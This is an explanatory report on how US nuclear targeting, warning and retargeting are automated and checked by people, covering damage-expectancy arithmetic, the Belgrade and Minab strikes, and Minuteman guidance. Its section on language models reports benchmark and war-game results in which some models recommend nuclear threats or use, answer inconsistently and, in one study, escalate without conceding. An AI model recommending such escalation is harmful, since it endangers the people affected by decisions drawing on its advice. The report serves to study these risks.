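# Automation of Nuclear Warhead Targeting and the Role of Human Verification

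## What is automated, what is checked, and by whom

Nuclear targeting means choosing the places a state's nuclear weapons would strike, matching weapons to those places and preparing the data that would send them there. Computers have done much of the arithmetic for decades. They also process signals from the radars and satellites used to detect an incoming attack. People choose the inputs, review the outputs and decide whether to fire.

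All of this is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which leaders direct nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists five functions of NC3: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces once someone has decided. In his scheme, targeting falls mostly under planning and warning mostly under monitoring.

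The detailed public accounts are mainly American and do not apply well to other countries. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from a US think tank (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), describes China's system as much simpler than the American and Russian ones, and India's and Pakistan's as more centralized. Governments also classify a great deal, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner acknowledge that they inferred some of what they describe from open sources.

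### The chain of work

The steps, in order, are maintaining the target database, choosing targets, assigning weapons, calculating trajectories, checking and loading the data, monitoring for attack, assessing a warning, deciding, and transmitting the order. Preparation traditionally takes months. Monitoring for attack is continuous, and everything from a warning to an order may have to happen within minutes.

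A target database lists possible targets, with their locations and the intelligence on each. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, an official handbook chapter, describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency adds to the US database. Structural engineers build a numerical model of a target and estimate how it would respond to weapons of various yields. The result is a vulnerability number, which goes into the database. Software does the calculations, but the engineers supply simplifying assumptions about how the structure behaves, and a poor assumption passes into later stages with nothing to distinguish it from a good one.

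US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and the regional commands then nominate, vet and select targets under guidance from the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Planners assign weapons by comparing their yield and accuracy with the target's vulnerability, size and defenses. They choose an aimpoint, check which forces are available and resolve timing conflicts.

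GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991) reported that a new war plan took about 18 months to develop and came into effect every October 1. GAO, which audits for Congress, had no access to the policy documents, so it could not fully confirm that the process worked as officials described. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012) found that the process for developing guidance was consistent with the earlier one, although the plan's structure and the number of targets had changed.

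Next, software calculates the flight path. Someone has to check and load the weapon's targeting data, the coordinates and settings that determine where it goes and how it detonates. Little public information exists about this step. Saltini and colleagues describe officers who review and approve any change that software proposes, and shipboard networks that can pass new targeting data to a vessel's onboard systems without manual transfer. They rightly credit such networks with reducing human error, but a person who copies a coordinate by hand at least looks at it, and automatic transfer removes that step.

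Some of this preparation could take place during a crisis. Adaptive targeting means revising targets and their priority as new intelligence arrives, and Saltini and colleagues expect AI to speed it up. The officer who approves the changes would then have to do quickly the work that planners once did over months.

The Department of Defense divides the warning sequence into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors detect and report events, and analysts and software combine the reports with intelligence. Automated displays show the result, and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then judges whether an attack is in progress. The commander weighs the sensor data, including whether two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects agree (dual phenomenology). The commander of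 US Strategic Command validates missile warnings for other areas.

Saltini and colleagues describe software that raises an alert when data cross preset thresholds, then calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time of arrival. Other tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Human analysts verify the outputs, though Saltini and colleagues concede that short timelines leave much of the calculation to software configured in advance.

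Only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. Once the president has decided, pre-programmed systems can quickly compose the authenticated message, and ground stations, satellites and relay aircraft carry it to the forces.

### Two senses of verification

People use the word "verification" for checks at both ends of this chain, and the checks have little in common.

Data verification means checking that targets, targeting data and software are correct before any use. For example, an officer may compare a stored coordinate with the approved plan, or an engineer may test the program that calculated the flight path. There is usually enough time for a second person to repeat the check later. The checker also has something to compare against, such as the approved plan, although the comparison won't reveal errors in the plan itself.

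Attack verification means checking whether a warning of incoming missiles is true. The attack may be over in half an hour, and there is no approved answer on file to check the warning against. A false alarm does harm at once if leaders believe it, whereas a wrong target coordinate can stay in a computer for years and hurt nobody unless a launch is ordered.

Diplomats use "verification" in a third sense, to mean inspecting warheads and sites to confirm that a state is keeping a treaty. Shanahan lists this among the more promising jobs for AI, but it is not the sense meant here. Neither of the other two senses covers authentication, which confirms that an order really comes from the president but not that the warning behind it was sound.

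### One radar track, three kinds of software

When a radar follows an object for a short while, it produces a track, which is a list of positions and times. What happens next depends on the kind of software that receives the track.

Rule-based software follows rules written by people and gives the same output for the same input. To track a missile, for example, a programmer writes down the physics of unpowered flight and a set of conditions for an alert. The program fits a path to the object's recorded positions, projects where it would come down, and raises an alert if the result meets the conditions. An engineer who doubts the alert can trace which rule produced it. The weakness of such software is that it can mishandle cases nobody thought to write a rule for. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile early-warning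 systems work this way and pass their results to human operators for validation.

Machine learning derives its rules from example data instead. Developers would collect many labeled tracks (satellite, debris, test launch, simulated attack) and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Given the new track, the model returns a score, say 0.93 for "missile". That score may reflect a faint pattern that no rule-writer had noticed, but it may also reflect a coincidence in the examples. Nobody has a collection of real large-scale nuclear attacks to train on, so developers have to use tests and simulations.

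A model like this differs from rule-based software because no person wrote its rules, and usually no person can read them. Like rule-based software, it can give the same answer each time it gets the same input, if its developers freeze it after training.

A large language model is also a product of machine learning, trained on an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next. It would take the track as a string of numbers, perhaps alongside intelligence reports and the morning's news, and write a paragraph stating, for example, that the object is consistent with a test launch from a known range. Asked again, it might word the answer differently or reach another one. The model predicts text rather than calculating a trajectory, although a developer can connect it to a program that calculates one. It is attractive mainly because it can combine material in many forms, but readers can't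 easily tell from a fluent paragraph whether it is right.

Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were still too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Because these models change quickly, whether they are still brittle needs to be retested with each generation. Opacity will probably remain a problem for longer, since a model's answers can improve without anyone better understanding how it produces them.

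Loose use of the term "AI" makes the experts seem to disagree more than they do. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, and they count rule-based programs as AI. Shanahan writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. If he means the newer methods, both statements could be true. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with March 2025 testimony, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, in which the head of US Strategic Command spoke of adopting AI and machine learning into the "nuclear systems architecture". Mishra and Reiner also describe NORAD's Pathfinder tool, which fuses data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, as an example of machine learning in use.

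Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because laboratory research and safety evaluations do not show that anyone has put a language model into a warning center.

### Calculating, recommending, checking, deciding

"Should AI do this?" is too coarse a question, because one can give a machine at least four different jobs at the same step.

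An automated system can calculate, for example, where a missile would land. It can recommend, for example by ranking targets or listing response options for a commander. It can check the work of a person or another machine against a second source and flag a mismatch. It can also decide, acting without a person's approval.

An automated recommendation or check can become a decision. A ranked list more or less determines the choice if the officer has ninety seconds and always takes the top entry, even though the list is nominally a recommendation. Saltini and colleagues describe systems that match satellite detections with radar tracks to filter out false alarms. A program that flags a doubtful detection and leaves it on the screen is checking it, but one that removes the detection before anyone sees it has made a decision that the analyst downstream cannot dispute.

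By that standard, machines already make some small decisions, such as when an alert sounds. Saltini and colleagues state, however, that the American decision-support systems they describe do not make launch decisions. Their glossary includes "fail-deadly" systems, which treat a loss of communication as a sign of attack and may respond automatically. It does not link the term to any particular country, so it is not evidence that any particular country has built such a system.

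### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in such a system come from conventional weapons. A human is in the loop when the system "require[s] human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", wording that the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* attributes to a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012. More generally, a human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves, and on the loop when it acts unless a person stops it.

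If the operator does nothing, whether because they are asleep, confused or cut off, a system that needs their approval will not proceed, but a supervised one will.

American policy on autonomous weapons treats the second arrangement as a form of autonomy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 policy, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons under an operator's supervision, according to a passage quoted by DefenseScoop (2023). The new text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

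These definitions fit nuclear warning badly because they concern weapons that engage targets, and a program that classifies a radar track does not engage a target. American policy on nuclear use is broader. It promises a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. Other nuclear states have made looser pledges of human control. But neither the definitions nor the American policy specifies what the person must know. A commander who approves an option based on a display that software has filled, filtered and ranked is in the loop under any of them, even if the commander checks nothing.

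### What human error does and does not justify

People who watch screens for rare events get tired and miss things, and people who copy numbers copy some of them wrong. At each step, these errors may justify replacing the human check, adding a machine check to it, or changing the work so that people make fewer mistakes. Advocates of automation often go straight to the first option.

Replacing the human check with a machine makes sense only if the machine does better on the same cases, including the rare ones. Human failure rates alone cannot show that. Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks, but he warns against assuming by reflex that AI is the right answer. He worries equally about people who trust machines too readily (automation bias) and people who dismiss a machine's output on gut instinct.

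Adding a machine check to a human one is sometimes a safe compromise, depending on whether the two miss the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer misses one wrong coordinate in ten and a program also misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one wrong coordinate in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same faulty intelligence report, they may miss the same errors, and the second check then adds confidence without catching anything more.

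For warnings, the state must also decide whether the person and the machine have to agree before an alarm is raised. Letting either raise it alone reduces missed attacks but produces more false alarms, and requiring both to agree does the reverse. Engineering cannot settle this choice, because it depends on which mistake the state considers worse.

Changing how the work is done gets less attention, perhaps because no one sells it as a product. It could mean shorter watches, a clearer display, or a plan that gives the officer more time before an answer is due. Such changes try to remove the cause of the error while leaving the officer's authority unchanged. Whether they are enough depends on how much of the error comes from working conditions rather than the task itself. Finding out requires measuring people's mistakes before and after the change.

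## Choosing targets and assigning weapons

Until 1960 the US Air Force and Navy disagreed about what to hit in a nuclear war and had no single plan. President Eisenhower then put the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, in charge of a joint staff that would draw up one target list and one attack plan. American planners worked from versions of that plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), until 2003.

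The first SIOP, for 1962, contained retaliatory and preemptive options against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. According to *Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the nine nuclear states' targeting, the plan covered nuclear forces, airfields, control centers and at least 130 cities. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the expected casualties in the Soviet Union and China in the hundreds of millions. They also expected mass casualties in Poland because it hosted Soviet air defenses, which met the criteria for a target whether or not anyone intended to punish Poland.

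Before the move to "flexible response" in the 1960s, a president under attack could do nothing or order a massive counterattack. The new policy required planners to prepare a range of attacks, some of them small. GAO described the move as the most significant change in presidential guidance up to 1991.

The collapse of the Warsaw Pact and then the Soviet Union eliminated thousands of targets, and planners could not update the planning system fast enough. Strategic Command rebuilt it as a "living SIOP" that they could update more quickly. This was still too rigid, and in 2003 the military replaced it with a family of plans for more adversaries and scenarios. The current plan, OPLAN 8010-12, took effect in 2012, and the military has revised it several times. Kristensen and colleagues believe that it covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

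The partly declassified preamble to that plan describes attacking an enemy "system" at the points that hold it together and leaving some of its parts untouched. Kristensen and colleagues think this approach helps explain how the United States could cut its deployed warheads by so much. But it requires more judgement from planners, who have to know which installations the others depend on and can't learn this from a list of installations.

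### From guidance to a target list

The documents that convey a president's wishes to the planners get longer at each stage. In 1991 the president's directive was broad, the secretary of defense's guidance ran to fewer than 20 pages, and the nuclear annex from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ran to about 250. The annex set the number of attack options and, for each one, its aim, the circumstances for its use and the damage it should do.

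Officials have to supply all that added detail, and some of it rests on beliefs that nobody can test. In guidance issued in 1974 and since declassified, the secretary of defense called for moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of each enemy's war-supporting economy. He also told planners to withhold some attacks on the enemy's highest command, so that its leaders could understand the purpose of the American attack and agree to stop. A planner can enter the 70 percent figure into a computer, but the instruction about the leaders depends on a theory of how people behave during a nuclear attack on their country.

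Guidance can also go out of date, and the programs that help planners assign weapons would run just as smoothly on old guidance. In 2012 GAO found that the chairman's guidance dated from 2004, although the secretary of defense had issued new guidance in 2008. The Joint Staff had put off the revision, first until a policy review was finished and then to wait for new presidential guidance.

To make the target list, the 1991 staff started with an inventory of possible targets kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). They selected the installations they believed fitted the guidance and called the result the National Target Base. In 2012 Strategic Command described much the same process, saying its staff reviewed records in a DIA database and decided which installations were critical.

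Planners could also leave an important installation out of an attack option because of constraints such as the expected harm to civilians. American policy forbids deliberately targeting civilians, but it permits attacks on military targets near them if the harm is proportionate to the military aim. Software can estimate the harm, but people have to decide whether it is proportionate.

### What the software calculates

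Once people have chosen the installations and the required damage, much of the remaining work is arithmetic. In 1991 planners used a computer model to search for aimpoints where the lowest-yield weapon would do the required damage. The inputs were the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, and the target's location and hardness (its resistance to blast and other effects). Where possible, planners assigned one weapon to several targets.

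They then estimated the damage expectancy, the chance that a weapon arrives and does at least the specified damage. The Department of Defense publishes the formula, which has two steps:

- Probability of arrival = weapon reliability × chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch × chance of getting through defenses.
- Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage if the weapon arrives and detonates.

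Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon has a reliability of 0.90, a 0.95 chance of surviving until launch and a 0.90 chance of getting through defenses. Its probability of arrival is about 0.77. If it would do the required damage in 80 percent of the cases where it arrives, the damage expectancy is about 0.62. If intelligence analysts then decide the target is harder than they thought and lower the 80 percent to 60, that revision alone reduces the damage expectancy to about 0.46.

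GAO reported that estimates of the hardness of some Soviet targets had changed several times, and that only one change followed from anything the Soviets had done. The others came from nuclear-effects tests, computer studies and new intelligence. Planners could take a lower damage expectancy to mean that they needed better weapons or more of them. GAO also found that planners leaned toward conservative estimates because they wanted to be sure of meeting the objectives. A series of cautious estimates can therefore make a larger arsenal look necessary, even if each estimate is defensible.

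If one weapon gives too low a chance of sufficient damage, planners can assign a second. With the first set of invented numbers, two weapons that fail independently would raise that chance from 0.62 to about 0.85. Planners can also use two kinds of delivery system against one target, such as a land-based missile and a bomber, so that a fault in one doesn't affect the other. Neither method helps if the hardness estimate is wrong, because planners use the same estimate for both weapons. If the building is no longer a military site, a second weapon increases the chance of destroying it by mistake.

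Planners also had to stop one weapon's detonation from disabling the next. They did this partly by changing launch times and by speeding up or slowing down aircraft. GAO did not report how much of this scheduling a computer did.

Finally, another model estimated the damage expected from each attack option. No option had to reach a set level of damage. Planners and policymakers judged whether the result was good enough, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved the plan. Planners now estimate damage with a program called the Probability of Damage Calculator, according to Kristensen and colleagues, but very little is public about the assumptions behind the plans.

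### Adaptive targeting

The 1991 damage model left out what GAO calls "strategic relocatable targets", meaning weapons and other installations that can move. GAO did not explain the omission, but mobile targets undermine the calculation because an aimpoint is useful only while the target is still there.

The old planning cycle was also badly suited to sudden changes. Officials told GAO that forcing a significant change into the current SIOP, instead of waiting for the next one, could make the plan "unworkable". Adaptive targeting is meant to remove that delay. Saltini and colleagues contrast the older planning, which relied on fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics, with a system in which AI tools continually generate, evaluate and reorder strike options.

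They expect AI to help by searching satellite images and other sensor data for changes, adding what it finds to the target database, and looking for targets that have moved. It could then rank the targets by threat, importance and position, and suggest which weapon to reassign. After a strike, it could compare images to assess the damage.

Very little of this is documented for nuclear forces. In 2025 the head of Strategic Command named data processing, information sharing with allies and decision support as uses for AI in NC3. That is evidence of a plan to use AI, but not to let it choose targets. On targeting, Saltini and colleagues are mostly inferring. They write in the present tense that the system automatically adjusts the priority list when it detects a change, but they name no nuclear system that does so. They also don't make clear whether the list changes before or after an officer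 reviews it. Their deployed examples are conventional, in Ukraine and Israel.

Finding mobile launchers is perhaps the most tempting of these tasks to automate, but it is hard even for a good program. Developers would train an image classifier on pictures of launchers and of lookalikes such as fuel trucks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search area is covered by a million small images, 100 of which contain a launcher. If the classifier finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the other images, it will flag about 1,090 images in total, and about eleven in twelve of those flags will be wrong.

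A second sensor would remove many of those errors, but the check takes time. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour can be 20 kilometers away after half an hour. The launcher's owner will also use decoys and camouflage, and will presumably change them once it learns what the program looks for. The program's training pictures, mostly taken in peacetime, may not resemble a dispersed force in a crisis.

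Success in finding mobile launchers would create a different problem, because states make launchers mobile so that some will survive an attack and can retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues note that weapons that could seriously degrade a state's ability to retaliate can seem destabilizing to other nuclear states. A government that believed an American program could find its launchers would have a reason to fire them early, whether or not the program worked.

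A program can sort a list of targets, but someone must decide how much weight to give a target's importance relative to the threat it poses. If developers set these weights by hand, officials can argue about them. If a machine-learning system infers them from past decisions, it can learn only from exercises and conventional wars, because there are no nuclear campaigns to learn from.

### Two strikes on the wrong building

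No one has tested nuclear target checking in a nuclear war, so the best available evidence comes from conventional strikes that went wrong.

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred meters away. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that CIA officers had the procurement agency's street address but not its exact location. They estimated the location from the numbering on nearby streets, a method unsuited to aiming a bomb, and picked the wrong building.

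Reviewers then checked the proposed target against military and intelligence databases that were supposed to identify places American forces must not hit. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but none of those databases had its new location, so the reviewers found no embassy at the aimpoint. An intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. China's government rejected the American explanation that the strike was an accident.

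An independent check uses different data, methods or people from the work it examines. The reviews of the Belgrade target were not independent in this sense, so one outdated entry could make them all fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A person who had visited the embassy could have caught the error quickly.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The missiles hit the building that the planners had selected. Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had died.

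The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released the results when CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Most of what is public about the targeting therefore comes from unnamed officials. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. A White House spokeswoman responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

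The central error was the site's label in American databases, which listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The land had once belonged to a military compound, but by about 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base. Images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures. According to the Bloomberg investigation summarized in Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list a military site.

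Free Press Journal also cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. Perhaps the officials had older or poorer images, or looked at the right ones and did not recognize a school, but the published accounts do not establish which.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone had a warning in time. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* presents the analyst's note as never having reached the people choosing targets, and adds that later reviews of the building left the main database unchanged. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a different account from CNN's sources. They said that the targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and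 due for review, and that senior commanders approved strikes based on some of those records anyway. Two of the sources blamed haste and said that it contributed directly to the school strike. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this. Both accounts could be true, since commanders could have been warned that a record was old without being told that a school now stood there.

Officials told Bloomberg that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. These teams map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. According to Straight Arrow News, ProPublica reported that cuts had removed about 90 percent of the program. ProPublica also reported that the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one before officials restored a handful of positions.

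AI played a part in the Minab school strike, but how much is disputed. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. According to Bloomberg's account in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the system helped staff do in minutes target-list work that had once taken hours. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials familiar with the investigation said that some personnel expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, an example of automation bias, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own.

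Palantir's reply may be correct, but if the officers believed that the software was checking the intelligence, and the company never built it to do so, nobody was checking it. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. Such a tool could have caught the error in Minab if it had access to the analyst's 2019 note or to recent images. With access to only the main database, it would have had an old record and nothing that contradicted it.

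Nuclear planners normally have more time than Central Command had in February 2026, and a much slower approval process, but they also start from DIA records. CNN named two DIA databases, an older one called MIDB and a partly AI-driven replacement called MARS. AI could enter nuclear targeting through a shared database before anyone adopts an AI tool for choosing nuclear targets, though this is an inference, because GAO did not name the database that Strategic Command used. A wrong label in such a database would pass through every calculation of yield, accuracy and damage without causing an error message.

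### Language models in nuclear scenarios

A large language model could use intelligence and guidance to draft a short list of response options for a commander. Researchers have begun to test what such models recommend, but on broader questions than which target to hit.

The largest of these tests is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI released in August 2026. International relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and 75 concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear program, and acquiring nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added or removed framing sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models.

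In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 percent of responses from ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models.

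The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. The table shows how often all five runs of an escalation prompt produced the same answer, and how often they were split between nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

| Model | All five runs agree | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
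| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Part of this disagreement comes from the test, because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer, and they shuffled the order of the options on every run. A military user could reduce the randomness to get more repeatable advice, but the advice would be no better, and the repeatability would hide how close the model was to choosing another option. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

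Wording affected some models' answers. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five. The two sentences always appeared together, so the test can't show which one had the effect. Still, an officer who mentions a nuclear strike when asking for options may be influencing which options the model lists.

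Changing the country the model advised had a larger effect. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of answers were nuclear when the model was advising North Korea, and about 10 percent when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because states have different doctrines. In a small sample that they examined closely, a quarter of the responses written for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

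The benchmark's fixed options are a weakness. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Real planners would want to see those conditions, which a multiple-choice answer leaves out.

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used a more open format in a 2026 war-game study, in which language models led opposing states through a crisis over many turns. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models' behavior fitted several classic theories of strategy, but the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced their violence but never conceded or withdrew.

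That contrasts with a benchmark in which nuclear use was rare. The format may explain much of the difference, since a model that answers one question has no opponent to react to and no losses to recover. If so, a low rate of nuclear recommendations on single questions is weak evidence of how the same model would advise a commander through a long crisis. A model's moves as the leader of an invented state also can't show what it would recommend as one of several sources of advice to a human staff.

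Neither study tested whether a model could pick an installation, match a weapon to it or notice an outdated record, so neither can show whether language models would be good at targeting. The studies are more relevant to drafting options, where an officer who asks once sees only one of several answers the model might have given. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so their benchmark cannot show whether officers given the same scenarios would disagree with one another just as often.

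## Calculating the trajectory and loading the target data

Once planners have assigned a missile to an aimpoint, they need a flight path that ends there and a way to load the data into the missile.

### How a ballistic missile reaches a fixed point

A ballistic missile's engines push it for a few minutes. The guidance computer has to get the missile's position, speed and direction right by the time they stop, because after that gravity and the air largely determine where it comes down.

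*Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (Shirriff, 2024) describes how this American land-based missile reaches its target. A flight typically takes about 35 minutes, and the three main rocket stages burn for only the first three minutes. A small fourth stage then makes finer adjustments before it releases the warhead, which coasts the rest of the way.

Engineers calculate the path before launch. During powered flight the missile measures its own motion, a method called inertial guidance. Gyroscopes hold a small platform in a fixed orientation while the missile turns around it, and three accelerometers on the platform measure acceleration in three perpendicular directions. The computer then does two sums, many times over:

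- Velocity = starting velocity + acceleration added up over time.
- Position = starting position + velocity added up over time.

Accelerometers can't sense gravity (one in free fall reads zero), so the computer adds gravity's pull from a stored model. It compares the result with the planned path and steers the missile back toward that path.

An enemy can't jam this method because it uses no outside signal, but small errors grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accelerometer reads 0.0001 meters per second squared too high for 180 seconds. When the engines stop, the computer's velocity is wrong by 1.8 centimeters per second and its position by 1.6 meters. Over 30 minutes of coasting, the velocity error would add about 32 meters, ignoring the effects of gravity and air. The computer couldn't detect the mistake from its calculated velocity and position alone. Shirriff puts the Minuteman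 III's accuracy at 200 meters over 13,000 kilometers, which requires extremely good sensors.

The main history of this technology is *Inventing Accuracy*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990). He follows missile guidance through a succession of weapons and traces self-contained navigation to social as well as physical forces. In a passage that Loukissas (2006) quotes in *Reading Response*, MacKenzie asks whether any layer of technical fact is beyond rational dispute.

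The equations of motion are probably as certain as anyone will get them, but the accuracy of a missile in war is less certain. American crews tested Minuteman missiles by firing them west from California into the Pacific, whereas in a war the missiles would have flown over the North Pole, through different gravity and weather. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, told Congress in 1974 that the tests were of little help in predicting accuracy against Soviet targets. He joked that the United States could devastate Eniwetok, an atoll near the test area. According to the Department of Defense's official history *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine*, he still sought money to improve the guidance system, and opponents in the Senate objected that greater accuracy would look like preparation for a first strike.

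### From tapes to consoles

Crews originally had to turn a Minuteman I missile in its silo to face its target. Surveyors measured the direction of the North Star outside the silo, carried that direction inside through further measurements, and used a beam of light to line up the guidance platform. Later models eliminated most of this work by turning a mirror inside the guidance system instead of the missile.

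Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* describes how Strategic Air Command headquarters prepared a tape of target data, which a targeting team took to each silo to replace the old one. This process was tolerable for a single massive strike on fixed targets but far too slow for flexible response.

In the 1970s the Air Force introduced Command Data Buffer, which let headquarters send new coordinates to a missile base or a launch crew. A computer calculated the trajectories and transmitted the data to the missiles, so nobody had to visit the silos. All Minuteman III bases had the system by 1977.

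REACT (Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting) replaced it in the mid-1990s. It put the two launch officers side by side at one console and sped up retargeting. Before REACT, messages came out on several racks of equipment, and an officer had to get up and collect the copies. The Air Force worried that years of piecemeal additions had left crews overloaded and more likely to make mistakes in a crisis. It also wanted faster retargeting because the Soviet Union was deploying more mobile weapons.

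| Method | Time for one missile | Time for the whole force |
|---|---|---|
| Tape loaded at the silo | 16 to 24 hours | 45 days |
| Command Data Buffer | 25 to 40 minutes | About 20 hours |
| REACT | A few minutes | Under 10 hours |

None of these times comes from an official document. The figures for tape and the 25 minutes for Command Data Buffer come from Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear history. The "few minutes" for REACT comes from the Federation of American Scientists' page *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, which gives 30 or 40 minutes for the same tasks under the older system. The ten-hour figure comes from *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a website about the Minuteman.

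Official accounts support the trend toward faster retargeting but give no times. The Pentagon history describes Command Data Buffer as a program that would "dramatically reduce" retargeting time. Payne, an Air Force officer, writes in the article *The Minuteman III legacy* that REACT "significantly shortened" it.

The Command Data Buffer figures are consistent with one another. The system could retarget only one missile at a time in each squadron of 50, though the squadrons worked in parallel, so 50 missiles at 25 minutes each would take just under 21 hours. The REACT figures are less consistent. If that system also handled one missile at a time, ten hours would allow 12 minutes for each, which is more than "a few" minutes. The sources' figures may cover different parts of the job.

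REACT shortened the step between receiving a target's location and having a missile ready, but it did not help ensure that the location was correct. The Minuteman website therefore overstates what faster loading can do when it suggests that REACT lets crews shift nuclear missiles from target to target like artillery.

### The 1994 detargeting pledge

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would have their strategic nuclear missiles detargeted by 30 May. The *Moscow Declaration* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, states that the missiles "will not be targeted" after that date, but it does not define "targeted" or provide for inspections. On 31 May the US Defense Department reported that it had carried out its side, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*.

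FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* explains that the pledge left three of the four American missile types (Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper) with no target data. The Minuteman III's older computer needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Air Force set it to points in the open ocean. An accidental launch with those settings would have sent the warheads into the sea.

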